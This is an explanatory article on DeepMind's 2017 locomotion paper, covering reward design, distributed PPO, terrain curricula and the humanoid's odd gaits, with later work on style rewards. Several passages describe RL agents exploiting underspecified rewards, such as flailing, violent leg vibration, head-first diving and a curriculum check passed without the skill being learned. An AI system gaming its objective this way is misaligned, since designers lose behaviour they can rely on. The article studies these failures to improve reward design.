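# DeepMind's 2017 paper "Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" and the odd gaits it produced

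## The question the paper asked and how its agents were trained

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), by Nicolas Heess, Dhruva TB and ten colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, is about how simulated bodies can learn to move. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. They put a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid on computer-generated obstacle courses and rewarded them mainly for forward velocity. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, though the humanoid's gait, or repeated pattern of limb movement, was often strange.

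The program that learns is the agent. It acts in short time steps. At each step it receives measurements of its situation, its policy turns them into an action, and a formula called the reward function returns a number. In this paper the policy is a neural network and the action is a set of torques, the turning forces at the joints. An episode is one attempt at a course, from the start until time runs out or the body falls. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to raise the expected total reward:

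$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is random so that the agent tries new actions. For each situation, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over torques, and the agent draws its action from that curve.

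Chance also enters through the network's starting weights and through the simulation. A number called the random seed fixes these chance elements for each training run, and changing it can greatly affect the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally be taken as evidence of a real difference between two methods. One good run or video is therefore weak evidence of what a method usually produces.

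### The trouble with hand-made rewards

Winning defines the goal in Go, and the score defines it in an Atari game, but movement has no such measure. In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, DeepMind's post announcing the work, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) asked how anyone would describe the process of performing a backflip, or even a jump. At the time, designers usually wrote the reward function by hand, adding terms until the body moved as they wanted, or derived it from demonstrations.

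Earlier papers show how researchers adjusted rewards by hand. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the researchers added a penalty for hard foot impacts to their walker's reward to get a smooth walk rather than a hop. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), the rewards for a biped and a quadruped subtract points for effort and impact. An agent that loses points at every step may do best by ending the episode quickly, so the researchers added a small constant reward per step to make longer episodes worthwhile. Penalties for effort and for falling also create local optima, behaviours that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would score higher. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) lists two that appear early in training: staying at the starting point and diving forward slowly.

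Heess and colleagues called rewards of this kind brittle, meaning that a slight modification can produce unexpected behaviour. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) later showed the same sensitivity by varying only the survival bonus, the constant reward that a simulated walker receives at each step for staying upright. With the default bonus of 1, the walker learned to walk. With no bonus, a basic walking gait was too hard to discover and the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The experiment used a different learning algorithm from DeepMind's, so the exact values do not carry over.

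Researchers still design detailed locomotion rewards by hand. The reward in *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) is a weighted sum of 19 terms, including penalties for foot sliding, joint acceleration and arms that stray from their usual position. Some researchers now use language models to write the reward, but *MAPL* (2026), a paper on training legged robots from preferences, reports that this still takes substantial manual tuning on complex tasks.

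Heess and colleagues proposed keeping the reward simple, on the premise that rich and robust behaviour will emerge if the environment is rich and varied enough. A course that mixes easy and hard obstacles can lead an agent towards solutions it would hardly find otherwise. An agent learns to clear a hurdle only if it sometimes gets over one by accident, which is likely with a low hurdle and very unlikely with a tall one, so the low hurdles make the tall ones learnable. The researchers called this an implicit curriculum, a curriculum being an ordering of training tasks from easy to hard.

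Their other reason concerns overfitting. They suspected that much of the known sensitivity to reward functions came from agents finding peculiar ways of moving that happened to work in one fixed setting. Across many different terrains, these solutions should start to fail and score lower than sturdier ones, so training should favour the sturdier ones. This is plausible, but varied terrain does nothing to separate two gaits that cope equally well with new ground, however odd one of them looks. They said they did not claim that environmental variation would be sufficient.

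### Bodies, courses and senses

All the experiments ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The three bodies differ mostly in complexity, which the paper describes by the number of degrees of freedom (the independent ways a body can move) and actuated joints (those the policy can drive with a torque). The walker has the simplest task because the simulation confines it to a vertical plane, so it cannot topple sideways.

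| Body | Degrees of freedom | Actuated joints | Obstacles in training | Terrain heights it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar walker | 9 | 6 | hurdles, gaps, platforms, variable terrain | 50 points, from 2 m behind to 8 m ahead |
| Quadruped | 12 | 8 | hurdles with other obstacles, gaps, slalom walls, variable terrain | a grid from 1.2 m behind to 5.6 m ahead, 4 m to each side |
| Humanoid | 28 | 21 | hurdles, gaps, slalom walls, variable terrain | the same grid as the quadruped |

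The courses resemble levels of a platform game. The body has to jump or climb over hurdles of varying height and width, jump across gaps in the ground, and turn to get around slalom walls that block the direct path. It can jump onto platforms that hover above the ground or crouch underneath them. Variable terrain combines ramps, hills, gaps and similar features. A program generated a new course for every episode by drawing obstacles at random within ranges the researchers had set, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of movements.

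Some courses had one type of obstacle and others had several, and in some training runs the type changed from episode to episode. The researchers also built some courses where the obstacles grew harder along the track and others where the difficulty stayed statistically the same throughout. For any one body, the reward stayed the same whatever the obstacle, with no term for jumping on the hurdle course or turning among the walls. The researchers still had a good deal of design work to do, but it had moved from the reward to the terrain. The terrain work had a lasting influence, and the 2017 paper inspired the Locomotion framework in *dm_control* (2020), DeepMind's software library for simulated control tasks.

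The agents receive two sets of observations. Proprioceptive observations describe the body, including joint angles and how fast they are changing. The quadruped and the humanoid also get velocity, acceleration and rotation readings from the torso and have contact sensors on their feet and legs. The humanoid has torque sensors in its lower limbs too. Exteroceptive observations describe the task and the surroundings, mainly the agent's position relative to the centre of the track and the height of the ground at a set of points that move with the body. For the quadruped and the humanoid, these points are dense near the body and sparser further away. The agents have no camera.

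The policy network follows the same division. One sub-network receives only the proprioceptive observations, while the other receives only the exteroceptive ones and modulates the first. This is meant to separate the basic skill of moving from reading the ground ahead. The idea came from *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016), by Heess, Wayne and colleagues, who had modelled it loosely on the spinal cord and the cortex. Their low-level "spinal" network produced the joint commands from body sense alone, while a slower high-level network with access to every sensor steered it. In 2017 the researchers found that the split network learned much faster than an ordinary fully connected one. The agents therefore started with some built-in structure, as the researchers acknowledged when they wrote of imposing "only limited structure" on the policy.

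### Distributed proximal policy optimization

The training method is a policy gradient algorithm, a type that raises $J(\theta)$ directly. After each batch of experience, it adjusts the parameters to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Such algorithms are sensitive to step size because each batch is a noisy sample, and a large change based on it can ruin a working policy.

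Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method used in the 2015 paper with the foot-impact penalty, sets a hard limit on how much each update can change the policy. The change is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces the limit with a penalty on large changes. It needs only ordinary gradients, which makes it easier to spread over many machines and to combine with recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. Heess and colleagues built a distributed version, DPPO, in which many workers split the work and a process called the chief combines their results.

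1. Each worker runs the current policy in its own copy of the simulation and records situations, actions and rewards, in windows of $K$ steps.

2. The worker estimates the advantage of the actions, meaning how much better things went than expected. A second network $V_\phi$ supplies the expectation by predicting future reward from a given situation. For the step that opens a window, the estimate is
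$$\hat A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{i} r_{t+i}+\gamma^{K}V_\phi(s_{t+K})-V_\phi(s_t),$$
or the rewards collected, plus the prediction for what comes after the window, minus the prediction made at its start.

3. The worker computes the gradient of the objective
$$J_{PPO}(\theta)=\sum_t \rho_t\,\hat A_t-\lambda D.$$
Here $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio: the probability of the action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old policy that gathered the data. $D$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. If an action had a positive advantage, making it more likely raises the sum. The KL term charges for moving away from the old policy, at a price $\lambda$.

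4. The chief waits until enough workers have sent their gradients, averages them and updates the shared parameters. It does not wait for the slowest few, whose gradients it may drop. Workers and chief repeat this several times on the same batch, then train $V_\phi$ in the same manner to predict the returns more accurately.

5. The workers compare how far the policy moved with a target. If it moved much too far, $\lambda$ goes up and the next update is more cautious. If it hardly moved, $\lambda$ comes down.

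The algorithm has two further safeguards against changing the policy too much. It adds an extra penalty once the KL divergence exceeds twice the target, and a worker abandons the batch if the divergence exceeds four times the target. The researchers also tried letting workers update the parameters without waiting for one another, but synchronized averaging gave better results.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO's own paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), in the same month. They compared the adaptive penalty with a variant that clips the probability ratio, so that the objective offers no gain from pushing the ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. They used seven simulated control tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping reached 0.82 and the adaptive penalty 0.74 at best. Without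 either limit on step size, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. DeepMind had used the adaptive penalty, which scored somewhat lower than clipping in these tests. Clipping became the distinctive feature of PPO, and the algorithm remains a common baseline for legged robots because it is simple and copes well with large numbers of parallel simulations, according to *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026).

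### How the algorithm compared with its rivals

Heess and colleagues first tested DPPO on three tasks simpler than the obstacle courses. In two, the planar walker and the humanoid had to move forward over open ground. In the third, a two-jointed arm had to reach for a target that vanished before the arm could move, which tested whether DPPO could train a network with memory. They compared DPPO with TRPO and with A3C, an earlier DeepMind method from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) in which parallel learners update a shared network without waiting for one another.

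DPPO matched TRPO's performance on all three tasks, and adding workers cut training time. The researchers gave TRPO 100,000 samples per update, expecting it to do well with that many, while DPPO used batches of 24,000 to 128,000 time steps depending on the task. They thought TRPO could probably have managed these easy tasks with a smaller batch, so the comparison tests TRPO's reliability more fairly than its speed. DPPO also took less wall-clock time than A3C with the same number of workers.

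In an appendix, the paper cautions that a like-for-like comparison is difficult because the algorithms were written in different code bases, the A3C networks differed slightly from the others, and running time depends on programming choices as well as on the method. It leaves careful benchmarking to later work. This caveat is important because implementation can greatly affect results. When Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings, the average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A difference in speed between DeepMind's own implementations of DPPO and A3C therefore cannot settle which method is better. The paper's argument about rich environments does not depend on that ranking. It requires an algorithm that learns reliably, and DPPO's parity with TRPO is reasonable evidence of that, though only on tasks without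 obstacles.

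## What the agents learned

All three bodies learned to get past obstacles without a reward for any particular manoeuvre, but some did so more reliably than others. Heess and colleagues documented these skills mostly with descriptions, time-lapse images and a video. They plotted results from the obstacle courses only for two controlled comparisons.

### The walker and the quadruped

The planar walker developed a steady gait and learned to jump over hurdles and gaps. It walked over platforms or crouched to pass under them. By the end of training, it could jump hurdles nearly as tall as its own body. It learned these skills consistently across random seeds, although the paper does not give the number of seeds.

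The quadruped can move sideways, so it can go around an obstacle as well as over it. One of its courses mixed obstacles it could avoid with others it had to climb or jump, and it learned to tell them apart. It jumped up or forward to clear hurdles and gaps, and turned left or right at slalom walls. Turning briefly reduces forward velocity and therefore reward, but over a whole episode, a policy that gives up a little speed to get past a wall can still earn more than one that keeps pushing against it.

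Variable terrain was harder for the quadruped than it looks because its legs are short compared with the height of the bumps. It still learned to cross the terrain fairly reliably, with little variation between random seeds.

### The humanoid

For each type of terrain, Heess and colleagues obtained several humanoid agents that performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way. The researchers called other agents' gaits entertaining but visually unsatisfactory, and attributed them to redundancies in the task specification and to local optima.

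With the humanoid, runs with identical settings but different seeds produced much more varied behaviour than with the other two bodies. Some of the differences were associated with differences in learning speed and final performance, which suggests that the weaker runs had settled into a local optimum. Others were unrelated to performance, and the researchers interpreted these as alternative solutions to the same task. Someone choosing among trained agents can therefore use a low score to spot a poor local optimum, but can't use scores to choose between two gaits that earn the same reward.

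The humanoid's results were also sensitive to the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward, the initial weights and the rule for ending an episode. The researchers tried one rule that ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 m of the feet and another that ended it when the head came within 1.1 m of the ground. The successful agents show that a good-looking gait can be learned, but the researchers did not report what share of runs produced one, so its likelihood is unknown.

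To test robustness, the researchers built two more courses for the humanoid. One had terrain statistics rather different from those in training, and the other added see-saws and random forces on the torso. They judged the results by eye from video and described the robustness as moderately large. They gave no scores and reported no comparison with a humanoid trained on flat ground, so this test cannot show that the varied terrain made the humanoid robust.

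### Hurdles that grow along the course

To find out whether the arrangement of obstacles affects learning, Heess and colleagues trained one planar walker policy on courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random and another on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track. During training, they repeatedly tested both policies on a course with low hurdles and one with tall hurdles. The policy trained on the graded courses improved faster.

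The plot shows a representative policy, so the seed effects that Henderson and colleagues found could distort it. That is less of a concern here because the walker was consistent across seeds, but the plot is still weak evidence for any particular size of effect. It also shows only the speed of learning, not whether a walker on randomly mixed hurdles would eventually catch up.

Later work suggests that random training can level off well below what a curriculum achieves. In *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow routes across a map with platforms of different heights. One policy practised on random routes and another on routes chosen by a second network, which estimated how likely the current policy was to fail and was retrained as the policy improved. Both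 policies had the same design and reward. After 16,000 training epochs, average success at climbing platforms was 39.57% with random routes and 94.54% with the adaptive curriculum. The randomly trained policy reliably climbed only platforms up to about 0.3 m high.

Liu and colleagues also compared both methods with a handmade curriculum of fixed routes through ten levels of difficulty. These are the success rates at the hardest level after 50,000 epochs:

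| Obstacle | Random routes | Handmade curriculum | Adaptive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0% | 82% | 98% |
| Gaps | 0% | 30% | 96% |
| Parkour | 0% | 62% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 0% | 89% | 96% |

The handmade curriculum had done better earlier in training, with 78% on gaps after 5,000 epochs. Liu and colleagues think the policy adapted too closely to its fixed routes, the kind of overfitting DeepMind had hoped varied terrain would prevent. The adaptive curriculum did worse on the parkour obstacles, which require a specific manoeuvre that automatic sampling rarely finds. A curriculum can greatly affect what a robot ends up learning, though the adaptive version is much more elaborate than hurdles that grow along a track.

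### Policies on unfamiliar ground

In the other controlled comparison, Heess and colleagues examined whether difficult terrain produces sturdier gaits. They trained walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles, then tested representative policies with changes that the policies could not observe directly: different ground friction, scattered rubble, altered actuator strength, and uphill or downhill slopes.

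Training on hurdles gave a notable advantage in some cases, and the researchers described the overall result as a trend. This supports their idea that a demanding environment weeds out fragile solutions, since friction and actuator strength have no obvious connection with jumping hurdles. The support is limited because the plots show only average returns, normalised separately for each setting, and not how often a body fell or how far it travelled. Hurdles are also both harder and more varied than flat ground, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

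### What the training cost

Irpan (2018), in his critical survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, put the training at 64 workers for over 100 hours. The DeepMind paper does not define a worker, but if it means one CPU, as Irpan assumed, the total is at least 6,400 CPU hours. He was surprised that deep reinforcement learning could learn these running gaits at all, but disheartened by how much experience it needed.

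Irpan thought that an older controller with no training phase produced comparable behaviour. In *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* (2012), Tassa, Erez and Todorov had used the physics simulator to plan movements as the body moved. Their humanoid could get up from an arbitrary pose and recover from large disturbances. Irpan's description of the computation as near real time is accurate for simpler bodies, such as a one-legged hopper, but the humanoid's movements took seven times longer to compute than to perform on a standard PC.

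A planner with access to the simulator can work out the consequences of an action before taking it, while DeepMind's agents had to discover good actions by trial and error. Irpan acknowledged that this made the agents' task much harder, but asked why anyone would train a policy if planning helps so much. His comparison is a fair challenge to the efficiency of DeepMind's method, but it is less relevant to the claim that varied terrain can shape behaviour, because the planner was not learning from terrain.

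Training has since come to take far less computing time in some settings. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids to walk on rough terrain and withstand pushes in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They ran thousands of simulations in parallel and used algorithms that, unlike PPO, keep learning from stored experience. Comparing this with 6,400 CPU hours overstates the progress on any one task, because rough ground is an easier test than tall hurdles.

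### Terrain curricula on real robots

Researchers now commonly train legged robots on generated terrain that gets harder. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an influential version inspired by video games. Each of thousands of simulated robots has a terrain type and a difficulty level. A robot that walks past the edge of its terrain starts its next episode one level higher.

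This works when the designer can rank the tasks by difficulty, but it is hard to say whether walking slowly up stairs is easier than running on gravel. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the ranking by choosing tasks according to recent improvement:

$$\mathrm{LP}_j(\zeta)=R_j(\zeta)-R_{j-1}(\zeta),\qquad c_{j+1}(\zeta)\propto e^{\mathrm{LP}_j(\zeta)/\beta}$$

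$R_j(\zeta)$ is the average episode reward on task $\zeta$ at stage $j$, $\mathrm{LP}_j$ is the learning progress since the previous stage, and $c_{j+1}$ is the chance of drawing that task next. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates practice more on the tasks with the most progress. Tasks the robot has mastered and tasks it cannot yet begin to solve both show little progress, so they come up less often. With 600 combinations of speed, turning rate, terrain and difficulty, the policy reached 80% success within 1,500 training iterations. A version of the policy then controlled a real four-legged ANYmal D robot at up to 2.5 m/s on stairs, slopes and gravel.

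An automatic curriculum depends on how it measures competence. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid being trained to lift one leg, with a curriculum that advanced whenever the error averaged over joints and time was below 0.25 radians. The average stayed around 0.06 to 0.07 radians even though the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, so the curriculum advanced at every check although the robot had not learned the skill. This is a single case, but it shows an advantage of DeepMind's graded courses, where a walker had to get past the low hurdles to reach the tall ones.

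In *SOLO* (2026), Sun, Han and colleagues report one of the strongest recent results on a real humanoid. They trained a policy in simulation on 17 terrain variants, each with ten levels of difficulty, and ran it on a robot with a depth camera on its chest. An operator set the speed and direction with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 69 of 70 trials across seven obstacles, including stairs, a 50 cm gap and a 40 cm platform, and failed once on stepping stones. It also completed a 1.5 km outdoor route in one run without a reset or physical help. With only ten trials per obstacle, a robot with a true success rate of about 75% could still succeed in all ten.

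This result also partly answers Irpan's question about why anyone would train a policy. Training took about 174 hours on four graphics processors, but the trained network needs only about a millisecond per decision on the robot's onboard computer. It estimates the ground from camera images and doesn't need an exact simulation of the terrain ahead.

Some later robots have also developed useful behaviour that nobody explicitly rewarded. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid on generated terrain, then tested it on a gap and a drop outside the training range. It slowed before both, and at the drop it also lowered its body and jumped off with one foot forward to catch itself. In the simulated city scenes of *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), humanoids learned to sidestep through narrow spaces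 and wheeled robots learned to detour around stairs. These observations are qualitative, like most of the 2017 results, but they fit the claim that surroundings can bring out skills that the reward does not specify.

Later projects have used more complicated rewards. The reward for DeepMind's humanoid had five terms, while Li and colleagues used nine and Sun and colleagues used 21, plus a style reward for resembling reference clips of walking and turning. Some of the added terms limit wear on a real machine, which a simulated body does not need. Others deal with the terrain directly. For example, Sun and colleagues penalized landing a foot across an edge. Their result is therefore good evidence for generated terrain and a curriculum, but it cannot show that a simple reward would have been enough.

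Seo and colleagues deliberately kept their reward to fewer than ten terms, compared with the 20 or more they describe as traditional for humanoids. They wanted robust walking without enforcing a particular style. Their reward still penalizes extreme joint positions, crossed feet and a leaning torso, and they added mirrored training data to encourage a symmetrical walk.

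## Why a reward for forward progress left the gait open

Heess and colleagues suggested local optima and redundancies in the task specification as causes of the humanoid's odd gaits. A redundant specification would let an odd gait earn about as much reward as a natural one, whereas a humanoid stuck in a local optimum would earn more with a different gait. The reward formulas help to separate these explanations because they show which features of a gait affect the reward.

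### The three reward formulas

The paper's appendix gives one formula for each body:

$$r_{\text{walker}}=10\,v_x+0.5\,n_z-|\Delta_h-1.2|-10\,I[\Delta_h<0.3]-0.1\,\|u\|^2$$

$$r_{\text{quadruped}}=v_x+0.05\,n_z-0.01\,\|u\|^2$$

$$r_{\text{humanoid}}=\min(v_x,v_{\max})-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\|u\|^2+0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is velocity along the track, $v_y$ is sideways velocity and $y$ is the distance from the centre line. The squared control effort, $\|u\|^2$, is the sum of the squared joint commands. $n_z$ runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down. $\Delta_h$ is the height of the walker's torso above its feet, and $I[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cap on the speed reward, $v_{\max}$, was usually 4 m/s.

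The walker's reward formula includes posture. The walker gains up to half a point for an upright torso, loses points as its torso height departs from 1.2, and loses ten more if the torso drops below 0.3. Most of these amounts are small beside the reward for speed. The walker loses one point if it turns from upright to upside down, the same as if it slows by 0.1 m/s. The posture terms therefore probably explain only part of its steady gait. The walker also has only six driven joints and cannot leave its vertical plane, so it has fewer ways to move strangely.

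The only posture term in the quadruped's reward is for an upright torso. According to the main text, the quadruped and the humanoid both incur a penalty for straying from the centre of the track, but the quadruped's printed formula has no such term, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. This matters little here, because the penalty affects where a body goes more than how it moves its legs.

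The humanoid's reward formula has no term for the torso's tilt or the direction it faces, so running sideways along the track can earn as much as running forwards. It also has no term for arms, smoothness or symmetry. On symmetrical ground, any gait earns exactly the same reward as its mirror image, such as a skip that always leads with the left leg and one that always leads with the right, because sideways position and velocity enter the formula only as squares.

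The two alternative rules for ending an episode add some limits on the humanoid's posture, but neither constrains its arms. The rule based on the distance between head and feet prevents the humanoid from folding up but would allow it to lie stretched out on the ground. The rule based on the head's height above the ground prevents it from lying down or crouching deeply.

Heess and colleagues explained that the reward formulas differ between bodies because they had adapted each one from earlier rewards without careful tuning. The humanoid's reward therefore probably lacked a posture term because the earlier reward lacked one, not because the researchers had made a decision about style.

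A reward like this is underspecified: many behaviours satisfy it about equally well, including ones the designer would reject. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same term in work on legged robots. It reports that an agent rewarded for forward velocity often learns to flail its limbs or hit the ground hard.

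### What flailing costs the humanoid

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper's experiments. Suppose the humanoid runs at 3 m/s along the centre line with no sideways movement. Its reward per step is

$$3-0.005\times 3^2+0.02-0.02\,\|u\|^2=2.975-0.02\,\|u\|^2.$$

Suppose the humanoid flails its arms, adding 5 to the squared effort. This lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, or about 3% of 2.975. Near this speed, going 1 m/s faster would add about 0.97 points, so an extra 0.10 m/s or so would offset the loss. Above the 4 m/s cap, extra speed slightly lowers the reward, so it cannot offset the loss.

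Flailing can also offset its penalty by improving balance. If a fall would forfeit another 100 steps worth about 300 points in total, flailing offsets the penalty if it lowers the chance of a fall at each step by about 1 in 3,000. Losing future speed reward is a much stronger reason to stay upright than the constant reward of 0.02 per step.

The maximum effort penalty is also small. If each of the 21 joint commands ranges from −1 to 1, a common convention, full effort at every joint lowers the reward by only 0.42 per step.

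Flailing that adds enough speed or stability raises the total reward, so further training does not favor removing it. Flailing that adds neither lowers the reward, but it may persist because the policy is in a local optimum or because a 3% loss is hard to detect in noisy samples. Redundancy alone cannot explain useless flailing, since the formula penalizes torque in the arms as well as the legs.

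This makes the two diagnoses testable. A researcher could start from a natural-looking gait, continue training with the same reward, and compare its score with the odd gait's:

- If the natural gait earns clearly more, the odd gait was a local optimum.
- If they earn about the same, the reward is redundant between them.
- If the natural gait turns into the odd one as its score rises, the reward favours the odd gait.

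Heess and colleagues did not report such a test. Only some of the differences between seeds came with differences in performance, so each explanation probably applies to some of their agents.

### How researchers changed the gait, 2017–2022

Later researchers changed the gait by altering the starting poses, the training objective, the reward or the robot's range of movement. Their experiments help show which aspects of the gait the forward-progress reward did not determine.

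A DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers came closest to running the proposed test. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), Merel, Tassa and colleagues trained a more complex humanoid, with 56 driven joints, to run forward. It learned an extremely unnatural sideways skip when training episodes began from randomized poses. Its gait was much more natural, though still awkward, when episodes began from poses sampled from motion capture recordings of real people. The researchers called the effect dramatic and reliable.

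The reward in this comparison did not measure resemblance to a person, so the starting poses must have steered training towards a different gait. This would be expected if the reward was underspecified or if training settled in local optima. Merel and colleagues did not report the two gaits' scores, so the comparison cannot show whether the skip was worse or equally good.

Adding imitation produced more humanlike movement. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell recorded movement from simulated movement, and the policy earned reward when the discriminator classified its movement as recorded. Less than 30 seconds of recorded walking was enough to train a humanlike walk. The humanoid also learned a drunken walk and a chicken-like one, each from a single clip of roughly ten seconds, though this didn't work for every clip. The same body could evidently travel in many styles, and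 a reward for forward progress does little to determine which one it learns.

#### Symmetry and low effort

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, tried to get natural movement without recordings. They argued that researchers usually keep the energy penalty low to avoid disrupting the main task, so it does almost nothing to prevent excessive torque. This fits the illustrative example, where substantial flailing reduces the reward by only 3%.

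A high penalty creates the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues found that, without extra help, their simulated bodies typically learned to stand still or fall slowly. They therefore applied forces at the pelvis that pushed the body forward and steadied it from side to side, then weakened these forces as the policy improved, until the body could move unaided. The danger of such local optima helps explain why designers leave rewards underspecified, since the penalties that would rule out wasteful gaits can also stop the body from learning to walk.

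Yu and colleagues also added a symmetry term to the training objective:

$$L_{sym}(\theta)=\sum_i\big\|\pi_\theta(s_i)-\Psi_a\big(\pi_\theta(\Psi_o(s_i))\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the policy's average action in situation $s_i$. The function $\Psi_o$ swaps left and right in the situation, and $\Psi_a$ swaps them in the action. The term is zero when the policy responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action, and it grows as the policy controls the two sides of the body more differently. A left-leading skip and a right-leading skip would still score the same, but both would score worse than an otherwise equal symmetrical gait.

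The results for a simplified two-legged body at walking speed show that low effort and symmetry do not necessarily go together. Lower is better in both columns, and the symmetry index compares the average torques of the two legs.

| Training | Average effort | Symmetry index |
|---|---|---|
| Helping forces and symmetry term | 2.01 | 0.0153 |
| Helping forces only | 2.98 | 0.1126 |
| Plain PPO with a low effort penalty | 5.96 | 0.0416 |

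The plain PPO policy could walk without falling, but its motion was jerky and took almost three times the effort of the full method. Adding only the helping forces halved the effort but made the walk less symmetrical.

Even the full method did not fully determine the gait. At 7 m/s, a four-legged body learned to trot or gallop depending on the random seed. In preliminary tests, greatly strengthening the humanoid's legs made it hop. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the motion their method produced still fell short of animation based on recordings of real movement.

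#### Hand-made and learned style rewards

Escontrela and colleagues compared three rewards for a simulated four-legged A1 robot. The first rewarded only matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The second combined this task reward with 13 hand-made style terms, including penalties for torque, joint acceleration and hard contacts. The third combined the task reward with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd.

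The learned reward again used a discriminator, $D$, trained to output 1 for the dog's movements and −1 for the robot's:

$$r^{style}=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big],\qquad r=0.35\,r^{task}+0.65\,r^{style}$$

The style reward reaches 1 when the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as the dog's and falls to 0 when it confidently classifies the movement as the robot's. The robot is rewarded for moving generally like the dog but does not have to copy a particular sequence of poses, so it can still turn or change speed in ways that are not in the recording.

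The researchers measured each policy's cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. A lower figure means the robot uses less energy to carry its weight a given distance.

| Reward | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-made style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
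| Learned style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

With the task reward alone, the robot moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, using about 5 to 13 times as much energy as with the learned style. Speed tracking did not reveal the problem, because the robot came closest to the commanded speed at three of the four speeds. At a commanded 1.6 m/s, it averaged 1.61 m/s, compared with 1.52 m/s with the learned style. The researchers considered the motion too violent to try on a real robot, but the policy with the learned style did run on one.

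This is a more extreme case than DeepMind's humanoid because the task reward had no effort penalty. Escontrela and colleagues varied friction, body mass and motor strength during training, and disturbed the robot at random. If the task-only policy trained under the same variation, this did not prevent the vibration, which is a reason for caution about relying on varied training conditions to remove odd gaits.

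#### Natural gaits from a simple reward

A simple reward does not always produce a strange gait. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a real A1 robot to walk in about 20 minutes, without first training it in simulation. The robot earned the full speed reward when it moved at one to two times a target speed, and less outside that range. The only other term in the reward penalized turning. The researchers judged the resulting gaits naturalistic.

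Smith and colleagues restricted the robot's movements instead of adding style terms. Their policy chose target joint angles within a limited range around a default pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this restriction. DeepMind's humanoid had far more freedom, since its policy applied torques directly to 21 joints. The range of gaits a simple reward allows therefore depends partly on how the body can move.

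An early version of the reward had a different fault, which taught the robot to dive forward. It measured velocity in the direction the robot faced, so falling onto its head earned a high score, and the limited range of joint angles did not prevent this. Smith and colleagues fixed the fault by measuring only the part of the velocity parallel to the ground.

### Unrewarded joints and automated judges in 2026

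Bora gives a more general argument for why leaving a joint out of the reward can produce an odd posture. Even if the reward has no term for the joint's angle $q$, the angle usually has some small side effect, $g(q)$, on the rest of the score. If $g(q)$ always increases with $q$, the best angle is the joint's upper limit, $q_{\max}$, however slight the benefit. A penalty of $\mu(q-q_0)^2$ for leaving a neutral angle $q_0$ moves the best angle away from the limit, provided that the slope of $g$ stays below $2\mu(q_{\max}-q_0)$.

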